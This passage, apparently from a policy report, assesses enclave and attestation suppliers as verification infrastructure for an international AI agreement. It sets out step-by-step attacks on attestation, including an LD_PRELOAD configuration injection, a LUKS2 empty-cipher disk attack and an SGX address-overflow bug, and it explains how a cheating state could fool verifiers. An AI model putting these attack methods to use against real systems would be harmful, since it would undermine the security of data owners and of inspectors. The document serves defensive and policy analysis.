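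The engineer doubts that visiting every processor can scale, which seems right for an open network that anyone can join. Under an agreement, though, inspectors would have to visit each declared data centre anyway to count its chips, and they could record the identifiers on the same visit. The register would show that an approved chip was in the right building that day, but not what the building's owner did to it afterwards.

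### New memory encryption

Fresh encryption, which uses a counter for each write, is the only remedy for the memory attacks that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. It would make the listening attacks fail even in the owner's laboratory. That makes it the best fit for an agreement, but chipmakers would have to build it into new processors without losing too much speed or capacity, which Chuang and colleagues regard as an open research problem.

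Replacing the vulnerable hardware might cost less than replacing the AI chips, since the deterministic encryption is in the CPUs. The Dell server that NVIDIA documents has two CPUs and eight GPUs. States would still have to wait for the new processors and then install them across their data centres.

In the meantime, programmers can add changing values to sensitive data so that the same ciphertext does not recur. The Hacker News reports that the researchers recommend such countermeasures but expect them to be expensive. The countermeasures would have to cover Intel's signing program as well as the AI application, because protecting only the application leaves the attestation key exposed, and that key matters more to an inspector than the application's data.

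The owner could still attack a machine with fresh encryption, since the attack on Milan went through the security processor and did not involve reading encrypted memory. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort described by the Ritual engineer, aims for hardware that resists a wider range of attacks. One of its projects would regenerate a signing key from tiny physical variations in the chip, which probing tends to destroy. That project alone should take four years, and the initiative's full enclave design still needs a feasibility study.

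### Several roots of trust

An inspector could also avoid relying on any single manufacturer. If three checks each had a 10 per cent chance of being beaten, and the failures were independent, a cheat would beat all three only 0.1 per cent of the time:

`0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001`

Current enclaves are not independent in this sense. Intel and AMD servers both use deterministic memory encryption, and the same group attacked both with one kind of device. Combining an Intel report with an NVIDIA report did not provide two independent checks either, because Chuang and colleagues forged the first and borrowed the second. If one technique beats every check, the cheat's chance of success stays close to 10 per cent however many checks there are. Arm's design might eventually add variety, but Sakurai had to test it in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

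Custody of the servers matters more than the brand of chip, because a state that holds Intel, AMD and Arm servers in its own building can tamper with all three. The Ritual engineer recommends having different operators run the same workload, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. Cankaya's auditing environment relies on the same principle.

Adding operators weakens secrecy, however, because the data can leak from each one that receives it. This would be a serious drawback for a bank, or for a state whose models were being checked. Cankaya's environment limits the risk because only the agreed result leaves it. An enclave could add some protection there, but the inspector's confidence would come from comparing the separate computers' answers. A startup could write the comparison software, provided each side could check it and run its own copy.

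## Faults in the firms' software and in their claims

The interposer attacks exploited weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's chips, and none of the four startups could have prevented them. But the startups are responsible for the software they add, which starts enclaves, compares reports with approved values, encrypts disks and releases keys. A mistake in that software can let the machine's owner in without any special equipment, while the chip still signs a genuine report.

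### Settings that escape the measurement

One such mistake is incomplete measurement, in which the hash omits a setting that affects the program. A well-documented case comes from Meta, which is far larger than any of the four firms.

Meta processes some WhatsApp messages in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs so that AI can summarise them without Meta being able to read them. Trail of Bits audited the design before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), records 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

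One issue, described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), involved a configuration file that the system loaded after the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it like this:

1. The enclave starts with the approved software, and the chip records the approved hash.
2. The system loads the configuration file, where the insider has added a setting called `LD_PRELOAD` and the location of a malicious file.
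3. Because of this setting, Linux loads the malicious file along with the real program.
4. A user's phone asks for a report, finds the approved hash and sends its messages.
5. The malicious code copies the messages to another server.

Meta now restricts the characters that these settings can contain and rejects dangerous settings such as `LD_PRELOAD`. That may be enough to stop an insider from loading hostile code, but an inspector would need more, because a state might still be able to switch off a logging function with a harmless-looking setting such as `LOG=off`. This is why the policy in the invented inspection fixed the program's settings.

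Trail of Bits also found mistakes in how WhatsApp checked the reports. The app read the firmware's patch level from the report itself, where an attacker who had taken over old firmware could enter a false number. It now reads the level from AMD's certificate, which the firmware cannot forge.

The reports also contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have kept its report and connection keys and used them indefinitely to run an imitation server. Meta now ties each report to a single connection.

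Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the 28 issues by testing the system with malicious inputs and misbehaving components. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. According to Trail of Bits, the faults lay in the implementation, not in the basic idea of an enclave, and other companies are likely to repeat them.

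### Nine advisories for Contrast

Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, shared a fault with WhatsApp's design. On AMD servers, the measurements of both systems left out the hardware tables in which the BadAML attack hides its programs. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-g9ww-x58f-9g6m* (March 2026) warns that the omission let anyone in control of the host run code inside Contrast's confidential virtual machines.

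Researchers had published the BadAML attack in 2024, more than a year before the advisory. In the meantime, a state could have learned the attack from a conference paper while an inspector was relying on Contrast. The weakness was not specific to Contrast.

Meta and Edgeless Systems repaired the fault differently. Meta's start-up program now verifies the tables, and tampering changes the measurement. Edgeless Systems left the tables unmeasured but confined the programs inside them. PT Security's *PT-2026-29914 · Go · Github.Com/Edgelesssys/Contrast* (2026) explains that the kernel now checks each read and write they make and blocks access to private memory. Both repairs should stop the attack, but only Meta's would show an inspector that somebody had tried it. Edgeless Systems' Contrast never had the problem on Intel TDX, where the measurements include the tables.

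A second flaw, from April 2026, would have directly undermined the invented inspection, in which a guest agent inside the virtual machine enforced an approved policy with the hash `52ab`. Contrast's policies had a faulty rule about copying files into the virtual machine. A malicious process on the host could use it to overwrite security-critical files, which GitLab's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes as effectively "a full guest takeover". The state could have done this without altering the policy, so the verifier would still have received `52ab`.

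Another flaw affected the Coordinator, the program through which a user checks all the other workloads. When a Coordinator restarts, somebody has to supply its secret seed again. GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) explains that Contrast did not verify this seed, so an attacker could start a Coordinator with a valid manifest and their own seed, then redirect network traffic to it. A user who set a new manifest would not notice unless they compared the Coordinator's root certificate with the old one, which Contrast's command-line tool did not do by default.

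MarbleRun, another Edgeless Systems product with a Coordinator, had a similar fault. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Go package CLI commands susceptible to MITM attacks*, an attacker could redirect a user's commands to a second Coordinator that ran the same program under a different manifest. Edgeless Systems fixed the fault in version 1.4.0. A state that owns the building's network can easily redirect traffic, so an inspector should record the Coordinator's certificate at the start and compare it every time.

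Corgea's *github.com/edgelesssys/contrast* lists nine separate flaws in Contrast, with severity scores out of 10:

| Flaw | Year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tables could run code in the virtual machine (BadAML) | 2026 | 8.4, high |
| File-copying rule allowed the host to overwrite files | 2026 | 8.1, high |
| Software wrote workload secrets to logs | 2025 | 7.3, high |
| Software wrote workload secrets to logs (separate advisory) | 2025 | 7.3, high |
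| Attacker could impersonate the Coordinator | 2025 | 7.1, high |
| Virtual machine could accept an insecure encrypted disk | 2025 | 5.7, medium |
| Malformed data could crash part of the Coordinator | 2026 | 4.3, medium |
| Image downloader could send login details to the wrong server | 2026 | 3.7, low |
| Host could place its own data in a container's storage | 2025 | 3.5, low |

An inspector might rank these flaws differently. The two that leak secrets have high scores, but in an inspection most of the secrets would belong to the state that owns the machine. The flaw with the lowest score could matter more, because a state that can put its own data in a container's storage may be able to change what an approved program does.

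### A disk that only looks encrypted

The insecure disk in that table was part of a wider problem. Confidential virtual machines often store data on disks that the operator controls, and many protect it with LUKS2, a standard format for disk encryption on Linux. Its designers meant it for ordinary computers, where the main danger is theft of the disk. In confidential computing, the attacker can also alter the disk and return it to the virtual machine.

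A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that tells the computer which cipher, or encryption method, to use. One permitted cipher does nothing and returns the data unchanged. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) explains how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker writes a header that selects the empty cipher for both the disk's key and its data.
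2. The virtual machine tries to unlock the disk with its secret passphrase. With the empty cipher any passphrase works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the real one.
3. The virtual machine treats the disk as securely encrypted. It writes secrets to it in plain text and reads back any configuration that the attacker has put there.

An inspector would worry most about the configuration, since it could let a state change a program's behaviour after the chip had measured the program. The attack requires write access to the disk, which an outsider would have to break in to get but the machine's owner always has. Trail of Bits had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

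Trail of Bits first found the problem on 8 October 2025, during a security review, and eventually found it in eight systems. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* names three products from the firms compared here: Fortanix's Salmiac and Edgeless Systems' Constellation and Contrast.

Trail of Bits told both firms about the flaws on 18 October, and they had fixed all three products by the time it published on 30 October. The advisory for Constellation appeared after nine days, according to GCVE's *GHSA-hq76-6gh2-5g4q* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* gives the Constellation flaw a severity score of 8.3, compared with 5.7 for the related flaw in Contrast, so scores are a poor guide even for similar faults.

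The developers of cryptsetup, the program that opens LUKS2 disks, partly fixed the flaw. The program now rejects the empty cipher for the disk's key when there is a passphrase, but still allows it for the data. An attacker could copy the header from a disk that the virtual machine had formatted and change only the data cipher. Each product therefore had to copy the header into protected memory, where the attacker could not swap it, and then check that copy itself.

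Fortanix chose the method that Trail of Bits recommends. Its Salmiac software now protects the header with a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can recompute without a secret key, so Salmiac detects any change. Constellation instead checks that the header's fields contain safe values. This works with existing disks, but it is safe only if the developers thought of every dangerous field.

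A third method is to include the header in the measurement. This might suit an inspector best, because a remote verifier could then see how the disk was set up and refuse to release a key.

Updating the software solves the problem only if verifiers stop accepting the old version. A state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to keep running a vulnerable release as long as its hash remained on the approved list. Trail of Bits therefore advises anyone who checks attestation reports to reject versions from before the fix.

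### Older faults in Fortanix's SGX software

Two academic studies tested old versions of Fortanix software for Intel's SGX and found faults that Fortanix has since fixed. The studies are still useful as evidence of how such faults arise.

An SGX program usually runs on top of a runtime, a layer of software that protects it from the hostile operating system outside the enclave. The program and the operating system exchange data by passing memory addresses. The runtime must check that an address supplied from outside doesn't point into the enclave's own memory. Otherwise the attacker, who can't read that memory directly, could trick the enclave into reading or overwriting it.

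Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Two Worlds*, read the source code of eight open-source runtimes and found 35 vulnerabilities. They found new ones in every runtime, including Fortanix's Rust-EDP. Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and Fortanix had kept the connection between the enclave and the outside deliberately narrow. But the function that checked addresses contained an arithmetic mistake. In simplified form, it accepted a block of memory as safe if

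`start + length ≤ enclave start, or start ≥ enclave end`

Computer addresses have a maximum, and a sum that exceeds it starts again from zero. Suppose addresses run from 0 to 999 and the enclave occupies 900 to 989. An attacker supplies a block that starts at 950, with a length of 60. The sum is 1,010, which becomes 10. Since 10 is less than 900, the function accepts the block even though it starts inside the enclave.

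The attack required an enclave near the top of the address range, but SGX lets the attacker choose where to put it. By default, Rust automatically detects this kind of overflow only in test builds, not in the version customers run. The report led to a security patch in the Rust compiler.

Alder, Daniel and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Pandora*. Their tool runs an enclave program with mathematical symbols in place of real inputs, then works out whether any input from an attacker could cause a forbidden action. It examines the exact program that the chip measures, including the start-up code. The researchers applied it to 11 runtimes, with limits of 12 hours and 256 gigabytes of memory, and found 200 new vulnerable places in the code and 69 known ones.

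Fortanix's EnclaveOS had 51 of the 200 new faults, more than any other runtime. A research prototype had 50, Intel's own development kit had 24, and Rust-EDP had one. These figures count places in the code, not separate attacks. Of the 51 faults in EnclaveOS, 33 were missing protections against a family of Intel processor flaws disclosed in 2022. Fortanix fixed the problems in versions 3.29 to 3.32.

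One of the EnclaveOS faults involved the same kind of overflow as in Rust-EDP. The programmers had written a check for it, but the check used arithmetic that the C language leaves undefined, so the compiler removed it without warning. An inspector who read the source would have seen the check, and a reproducible build would have confirmed that the program came from that source, even though the program lacked the check. Inspectors therefore need to test the finished program as well.

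The gap between Fortanix's two products may partly reflect their different purposes. EnclaveOS acts as a small operating system that lets existing applications run in an enclave. Rust-EDP is for programs written specially for enclaves, with few connections to the outside. Anjuna's Seaglass also runs existing applications unchanged and supports SGX, but neither study tested it.

### What a short list of flaws means

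None of the three studies examined a product from Anjuna or Opaque, but that isn't evidence that their software is better or worse than Fortanix's or Edgeless Systems'. The number of known flaws in a product depends on how many it has and how hard people have looked for them. A product with 50 flaws has only one known flaw if reviewers find 2 per cent of them, while a product with 10 has nine if reviewers find 90 per cent.

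Openness affects how much scrutiny a product gets. Van Bulck and colleagues could review only open-source runtimes, because they worked by reading code. Edgeless Systems publishes its source code, which makes faults easier for outsiders to find. Fortanix privately gave its EnclaveOS source code to Alder and colleagues, who then found more faults in it than in any other runtime. Faults found through such openness would be a bad reason for an inspector to prefer a competitor that nobody had examined.

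A closed product can still be tested. Alder and colleagues used only the finished program to find 31 vulnerable places in SCONE, a runtime from another supplier. They warn that their tool could not explore every path through the larger programs, so a clean result would not show that a product was free of flaws. For EnclaveOS, they had to skip two functions the tool could not handle.

The studies tested Fortanix's EnclaveOS, Rust-EDP and Salmiac, but not Confidential Computing Manager or Data Security Manager, the products that would check reports and hold keys in an inspection. A flaw in these two products could be worse than one in a single enclave, because it might cause the verifier to accept bad reports from every machine.

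An inspector should therefore ask all four firms for a full outside audit of the versions they propose to supply. Meta's audit is a reasonable model, since the published report includes the faults Meta chose not to fix and its reasons for leaving them. An audit or security certificate is of little use if it assumes an honest operator or covers a version the firm has since replaced.

### Physical attacks in the firms' claims

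A supplier can also mislead customers about attacks that its software cannot stop. In October 2025, Dan Goodin of Ars Technica wrote that the interposer attacks raised questions about "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from large and small companies that use enclaves. The passage appears in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Goodin was criticizing the industry, and the passage does not show that any of the four startups misled its customers.

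Intel disclosed the limits of SGX servers' protection against physical attacks in 2021, well before the attacks were demonstrated. Any supplier that later promised to keep out the machine's owner was promising more than Intel did. Since October 2025, such a promise would also contradict published demonstrations of attacks on the affected processors.

Vaguer claims are harder to judge. According to the BadAML advisory, Contrast's attacker model assumes "an attacker with control over the host". This could cover everything an owner might do, including opening the case, or only control of the host's software, which is all that BadAML requires. An inspector should ask every supplier to state in writing whether its promises hold against an owner who attaches a device to the memory, and on which processors.

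A firm cannot repair the chip, but it can respond to physical attacks in its software. Meta added controls on which processors WhatsApp would trust, according to Trail of Bits, and publishes the identities of authorised machines in external logs. In an inspection, the inspector would have to draw up the list of authorised machines.

Fortanix deserves credit for looking into the physical weaknesses itself. In its October 2025 notice, Intel thanks Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx of Fortanix for reporting a potential attack that requires an interposer able to replay old memory contents. Intel ruled the attack out of scope, as it did the university researchers' findings. Intel doesn't say in the notice whether Beekman and Strackx had built a working device, so a state considering Fortanix as a supplier should ask them what they found and which of the firm's products it affects.

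## Customers, money and staying in business

An audit covers one version of a product. Under an agreement that lasts for years, a supplier would have to keep fixing flaws and issuing new approved hashes after the audit, and it could do so only while it had money and staff. Opaque shows how quickly a supplier can lose its staff. Investors valued the firm at about $300 million in February 2026, and Anthropic took over its team that October.

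### Who used Opaque's platform

In its funding announcement, OPAQUE (2026) lists ServiceNow, Anthropic, Encore Capital and Accenture as "customers and partners", without saying which are which. SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII* (2026) describes all four as customers. In slides from the same year, Opaque Systems describes three of them as "design partners" for a report on data leaks. A company on such a list may have a large working system, a trial or a joint marketing project.

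The best evidence of real use comes from ServiceNow, a business software company whose sales staff send questions about their commissions to a help desk. Microsoft explains that answering them meant gathering, anonymising and analysing sensitive data from several systems, which took days in the most complex cases. ServiceNow built AI agents for the job with Opaque and Microsoft's Azure team. According to *Vinay Pillai*, an admiring profile from Constellation Research, the agents cut response times to 8 seconds and answered accurately 74 per cent of the time.

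About a quarter of the answers were therefore inaccurate, and an enclave's signed report would have been as valid for those as for the accurate ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a higher figure from Opaque's marketing, which claimed that the platform could raise accuracy to as much as 99 per cent.

*OPAQUE Systems B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* lists four case studies, including two for organisations missing from the February announcement.

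| Organisation | Business | Public evidence of use | Other connection to Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Business software | Help-desk agents with reported results | Former employer of Opaque's chief executive |
| Accenture | Consulting | Case study | Investor |
| Anthropic | AI development | Named as a customer | Took over Opaque's team |
| Encore Capital | Debt collection | Named as a customer | None reported |
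| Bloomfilter | Software for managing software development | Case study | None reported |
| RiskStream Collaborative | Insurance industry group | Case study | None reported |

The connections in the last column weaken the evidence because, although Opaque's three best-known customers may well have liked the product, each had another reason to support it. Aaron Fulkerson, Opaque's chief executive, mentions his time at ServiceNow in Pulse 2.0's *OPAQUE*, and BigDATAwire reports Accenture's investment. An inspector would learn more from a customer that had chosen Opaque over its competitors in an open tender.

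### Health, government and defence

Opaque says it also has customers in healthcare and insurance, but its February announcement names no hospital or health insurer. Its closest government connection was an investment from Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. An Opaque press release reposted by ITWeb Africa mentions defence contractors that train models on classified intelligence, but as an example of organisations with sensitive data, not as customers.

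Fortanix developed its 2025 platform with NVIDIA for healthcare, finance and government. Those were the companies' target markets, and naming them doesn't show that a health service or a ministry is running the platform.

Work in regulated industries gives a supplier some useful experience, because customers there need records that outsiders can examine and must document changes to their systems. SiliconANGLE reports that Opaque's platform produces evidence meant to support compliance with European privacy law and the EU AI Act, among other standards. But an auditor who checks a hospital's security usually assumes that the hospital wants to keep intruders out, so passing the audit does little to show that the hospital itself couldn't forge the evidence.

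A framework for continuous attestation could bring commercial practice closer to what inspectors need. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has worked on it with companies. The framework is still a draft for public comment, and an annex relates it to existing rules for American defence contractors, health records and payment cards. If buyers in these industries began to ask for repeated checks, not just one at start-up, suppliers would have a commercial reason to build them.

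Opaque moved towards the language of verification in June 2026, when it launched version 3.0 of its platform and said it wanted to make "independent AI verification an open standard for enterprises and regulators". In practice, this meant a company could prove to a customer or regulator what its AI agents had done. Neither Opaque's February funding announcement nor its August announcement about TRACE, its format for recording agents' actions, mentions arms control or agreements between states.

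The closest precedent for an inspection is still the pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. None of the four startups was a named participant, which suggests that states could organise small confidential tests without buying a commercial platform. The pilot did not attempt to count and monitor thousands of chips, which would be a different kind of job.

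### How Opaque went from independence to Anthropic

Opaque raised $9.5 million in 2021 and $22 million in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE. The $24 million round of February 2026 brought its total funding to $55.5 million. Walden Catalyst, a venture capital firm, led the round, and Intel's investment arm also took part. The valuation of about $300 million included the new money, so the investors together bought roughly 8 per cent of the company:

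`24 / 300 = 0.08`

Abu Dhabi's research council was the only new investor named. The stake it bought in this round must have been smaller than 8 per cent, but the council was also a strategic partner. In May Opaque acquired technology from the Technology Innovation Institute, the council's applied research arm. The technology is for training AI models on confidential data and for encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

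Two of the techniques keep data secret through mathematics instead of relying only on a chip's protection. Multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, so someone with an interposer on the memory would see only ciphertext. That would protect a state's model from theft, but an inspector would need a separate proof that the computer had carried out the right calculation.

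Opaque launched version 3.0 on 23 June and handed TRACE to the Linux Foundation on 25 August. Less than two months later, its time as an independent company was ending. The press described the deal in different ways:

- On 14 October, Tătaru (2026), in *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to buy the startup for an undisclosed price. The article draws on Opaque's own announcement for the firm's history.
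- On the same day, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would absorb Opaque's technology and teams, and wanted to use confidential computing to make the work of AI agents more secure.
- On 19 October, Kovacs wrote that Anthropic "has acquired" the company.
- On 22 October, 三村 reported that Anthropic was taking in the team while Opaque moved to end its business.

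These reports can all be true, because a buyer can acquire a company, move its employees and then close what is left. The reports would also fit a deal in which Anthropic hired the staff and obtained the technology without taking over the whole company. The difference matters to Opaque's customers because a buyer of the whole company would normally take on its contracts. In the looser deal, Opaque might keep the contracts as it closes and have no staff left to carry them out.

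The practical result for an inspector is much the same, because the team that built the platform now works for a company whose computing would probably be covered by an AI agreement. Another of the firm's founders, Raluca Ada Popa, had already gone to a rival developer. According to Tătaru, Popa was Opaque's president until December 2024 and now leads security for Gemini at Google DeepMind.

If the large AI developers want enclave engineers, a small company supplying verification infrastructure for an agreement would struggle to outbid them and keep its staff. In November Anthropic completed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion, or nearly 1,700 times what Opaque had raised since its founding.

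### Customers and code after the sale

Customers of Opaque 3.0 host its main security components themselves, so their systems could keep running for a time without the company, but they would not stay safe for long without updates. The sale became public less than four months after the platform launched in June.

The open-source projects are in a better position, and 三村 reports that they will continue. TRACE has a neutral host, and PyPI lists its licence as Creative Commons Attribution, which lets anyone copy and adapt the specification if they credit the source. OPAQUE had also published Agent Manifest, Confidential MCP, Confidential A2A and the Agent Governance Toolkit.

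Permission to use code does not guarantee that anyone will maintain it. Imran Siddique created the Agent Governance Toolkit and was Opaque's chief platform officer when TRACE moved to the Linux Foundation. If the main contributors now have other duties at Anthropic, the projects may slow down unless AMD, Intel, Microsoft or others contribute more. An inspector planning to use TRACE should check who has contributed changes since October rather than how often people download it.

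Siddique justified the transfer at the time by saying that such evidence should be "not controlled by the vendor producing it". The sale supported his reasoning within weeks. A state that had depended on Opaque's private platform would now need a new supplier, but records built around TRACE could still be read and checked.

### The three remaining firms

Fortanix, Anjuna and Edgeless Systems all released new features or security fixes in 2026. Edgeless Systems also earns income from Privatemode, its AI service.

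Fixing flaws quickly is probably better evidence of a working firm than releasing new products is. Fortanix and Edgeless Systems both fixed the disk-encryption flaw within 12 days of Trail of Bits reporting it to them. That required a process for getting updates to customers and engineers who knew the code.

Still, none of this shows how long the firms can last. Opaque's sale followed soon after a major release, so recent activity is weak evidence that a firm will stay independent. A state choosing a supplier would need private information, including how much cash the firm has, how much of its income comes from its largest customer, and whether any investor can force a sale. It should also ask how many people understand the verifier well enough to repair it, because if only two or three do, losing one of them to another employer could do as much damage as a bankruptcy.

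### Competition from larger companies

The startups also compete with companies that build enclaves into their own products, as Apple, Meta, Google and Tinfoil do. Anthropic was studying confidential computing before the Opaque deal. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which summarizes research with Pattern Labs, describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. One aim was to keep outsiders from stealing Anthropic's model weights.

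Cloud companies sell enclaves directly to smaller AI firms. IBM's *Delivering AI where confidentiality really matters* describes how Jamworks, which makes an AI note-taking tool, used IBM's cloud to protect its customers' data and its own models. Jamworks could get the computers and the protection from one supplier. Even in Opaque's best-documented project, Microsoft's engineers helped design the system, and the customer might reasonably have asked whether it needed both companies.

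Chipmakers are moving into the same business as these startups. Intel offers a combined check of CPUs and GPUs, and NVIDIA offers fleet monitoring. Customers with enough expertise can also use the free Trustee verifier. Since checking a signed report increasingly comes with the hardware or costs nothing, a startup will find it hard to charge much for that alone.

An independent firm can still be useful to customers that have equipment from several manufacturers or a data centre with no internet connection. Large cloud companies have little reason to make a product that works equally well in a competitor's data centre. Inspectors would encounter both mixed equipment and offline sites, and they would also want a verifier made by someone other than the company or chipmaker whose evidence it checks. Of the remaining firms, Fortanix is probably the best placed to sell such a verifier for AI servers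 because its GPU support is stronger, while Edgeless Systems has the advantage of openness.

It is less clear that inspection would be a good business. If the parties to an agreement paid a firm $5 million a year to maintain its verifier, the expense would be small for governments, but investors had valued Opaque at 60 times that amount. Investors would expect the firm to put its best people on products with a larger market, or to accept a generous offer from an AI company. Governments could pay more, or give the work to a non-profit or public laboratory with no investors to satisfy.

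### Planning for the loss of a supplier

A state's contract could require the supplier to deposit its source code, build tools and documentation with a third party, and to let the state maintain the software if the supplier closes or is sold. The state would need this right even from Edgeless Systems, whose code is public but not free for production use.

Deposited code is useful only if someone else can work with it. The parties could test this once a year by asking a second team to fix a known flaw without the supplier's help. The team would have to build the program, get both sides to approve its new hash and install it on a test server. If the team took six months, the agreement would be exposed to every new flaw for six months after the supplier disappeared.

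If only the supplier holds the signing keys that authorise changes to the list of approved software, its closure would leave inspectors unable to accept a security fix, and its sale would pass the keys to the new owner. The inspectors should hold the keys from the start. The supplier could then propose updates but not approve them, and the parties could replace the supplier without setting up every data centre again.

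## Whether rival states could trust the same supplier

Holding the signing keys protects inspectors if a supplier closes or changes hands, but not if it is secretly working for the other side. If the United States and China agreed to use one firm's verifier in both countries' data centres, each government would have to trust that the firm would refuse orders from its rival, that the firm's code does what the firm claims, and that the chips sign only true reports. A firm can do a lot to remove the need to trust it and its code, but almost nothing to remove the need to trust the chips.

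Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* follows RFC 9334, a published architecture for attestation that separates the parts of the check. This separation makes it easier to see which parts the states could take over.

| Part of the check | Usual source | Could the two states replace that source? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, the program that compares a report with approved values | Enclave firm | Yes, each can run its own |
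| Reference values, the approved hashes | Software supplier | Yes, if both can build the software from source |
| Evidence, the signed report | Chip | Only by using other chips |
| Endorsement, the certificate for the chip's key | Chipmaker | Only by certifying the chips' keys themselves |

### Pressure on the firm

Fortanix, Anjuna and Opaque were all headquartered in California. When Fortanix (2022) announced a $90 million funding round, its investors included Intel's investment arm and In-Q-Tel, and its customers included several US government agencies. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests for the American intelligence community, also took a stake in Enveil, another security startup (Enveil, 2017).

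Anjuna's *About Us* lists Patricia Muoio as a board member. Muoio used to lead the Trusted Systems Research Group at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. According to Anjuna (2024), the US Navy successfully tested Llama 3 language models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs using Seaglass, but Anjuna's 2025 product list has no GPU product.

Security startups often have government customers and advisers, which might reassure American officials. But a Chinese negotiator could reject a verifier because its maker has an investor from American intelligence, even without proof of a back door. A smaller problem is that Intel owns stakes in Fortanix and Opaque, whose products check Intel's chips.

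The harm a compromised supplier could do depends on where its verifier runs. Beijing would worry that a verifier in a Chinese data centre might leak secrets or raise false alarms, and that one in an American data centre might accept false reports. One extra rule, such as one that accepts anything from a certain group of chips, could hide a thousand servers.

The Chinese government would fear that the US government could secretly order a firm to change its software, which goes further than the demands for records in a national security letter. Moving the firm's headquarters abroad would help only if its engineers and update systems moved too.

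Export controls could disrupt verification even without a secret order. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. If Washington applied similar restrictions to the verifier, the firm might be unable to send China a security fix. An agreement could grant a licence for all updates in advance, but China would still depend on Washington not to revoke the licence.

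If an AI company under inspection bought the supplier, as Anthropic bought Opaque, the supplier would immediately become unacceptable to the rival state. A contract could require both states' consent before a sale, but it couldn't stop an AI company from hiring the supplier's engineers.

### Is a German firm neutral enough?

Edgeless Systems comes from Bochum, Germany. HGI's *Edgeless Systems raises €1.45m to build open-source stack for confidential computing* lists American, German and Swiss investors in its first funding round. Edgeless Systems (2023) announced a second round, led by SquareOne of Berlin. Neither announcement lists an intelligence agency's fund as an investor.

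Tech.eu (2026) puts Edgeless Systems' total funding at €7.6 million and lists no round since March 2023. This total may count one round twice, because the database has two entries of €1.4 million from June 2021, eight days apart and with mostly the same investors. By comparison, Fortanix had raised more than $122 million by 2022. Edgeless Systems is small enough that an AI developer could buy it cheaply, so its independence might need legal protection.

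Washington would probably accept a supplier from an allied country for inspections in China, but might hesitate to let foreign software run alongside America's most valuable models. Such a supplier would give Beijing some distance from American secrecy orders, but Germany is a NATO member that cooperates with American intelligence, so Beijing would hardly regard it as neutral.

The larger difficulty is that Edgeless Systems' product, Contrast, relies on AMD's or Intel's enclaves. Every report its Coordinator accepts therefore depends on an American company's certificate, regardless of where Edgeless Systems is based. The firm's public code is a better reason to choose it than its nationality.

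### Checking the code instead of trusting the vendor

An enclave firm typically supplies both the program and the list of approved hashes. In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Poll and Meyer object that customers cannot audit where those hashes come from. They point out in their slides (2024) that any trusted software vendor could therefore attack its customers. The vendor would build a malicious version and put its hash on the approved list. The chip would measure that version correctly and sign a genuine report, and the hash would match.

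With public source code and a reproducible build, each state can calculate the approved hash for itself. In the notation of the slides:

`referenceValues = f(sourceCode)`

In practice, timestamps, random values, undeclared inputs and differences between compilers can all change the compiled program. Suppose the build process writes the time into the program. If the United States builds it at 10:00 and China at 10:01, they get different hashes, and neither can tell from the hashes whether the timestamp or a back door caused the difference. Poll and Meyer's remedies include specifying the exact version of every package and building in a sandbox that blocks undeclared inputs.

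Each state has to build the program and compute its hash itself. If the United States alone did this and gave China the hash, China would have to trust the United States as it would otherwise have to trust the vendor.

Poll and Meyer's code is the basis for system images in Edgeless Systems' Constellation and in Confidential Containers, the open-source project that Fortanix now supports. Contrast extends the idea to the user's command-line tool, which has the Coordinator's expected measurements built in. Edgeless Systems says that reproducible builds let users verify these measurements against the source. A state that built the tool itself would not have to rely on the company to tell it which Coordinator to accept.

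Some software is hard to build identically twice. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes compiling it inside an enclave, so that the enclave's attestation links the source code to the finished program. This requires few changes to a project, adds 42 seconds at the start and makes the build 14 per cent longer. It would suit two companies that both trust AMD, but two rival states would have to trust the chipmaker instead of the software vendor, and the chipmaker is where they are least likely to agree. If they used a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, which Gloria Z mentions as a common alternative, they would have to trust GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

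A vendor under pressure could also publish a clean program and send one customer a different one. A transparency log, like TRACE's public registry, makes this harder if the verifier rejects any program whose hash isn't in it. To target Beijing's inspectors, the vendor would have to list the special version publicly. The two states should also compare their copies of the log from time to time, in case its operator shows them different ones.

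These methods leave several gaps:

- Much firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot calculate its hash from source.
- A deliberate back door can look like an honest mistake. Several of the known flaws in Contrast would have been useful to a state that wanted to cheat, and they were all in public code.
- If both states use the same compromised compiler, they will produce the same malicious program, and the matching hashes will reassure them.

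The compiler problem has a laborious solution. Each state uses a compiler it trusts to rebuild the shared compiler from source, then uses the result to compile the same source again. Both states should end up with identical compilers.

### Model code that has to stay secret

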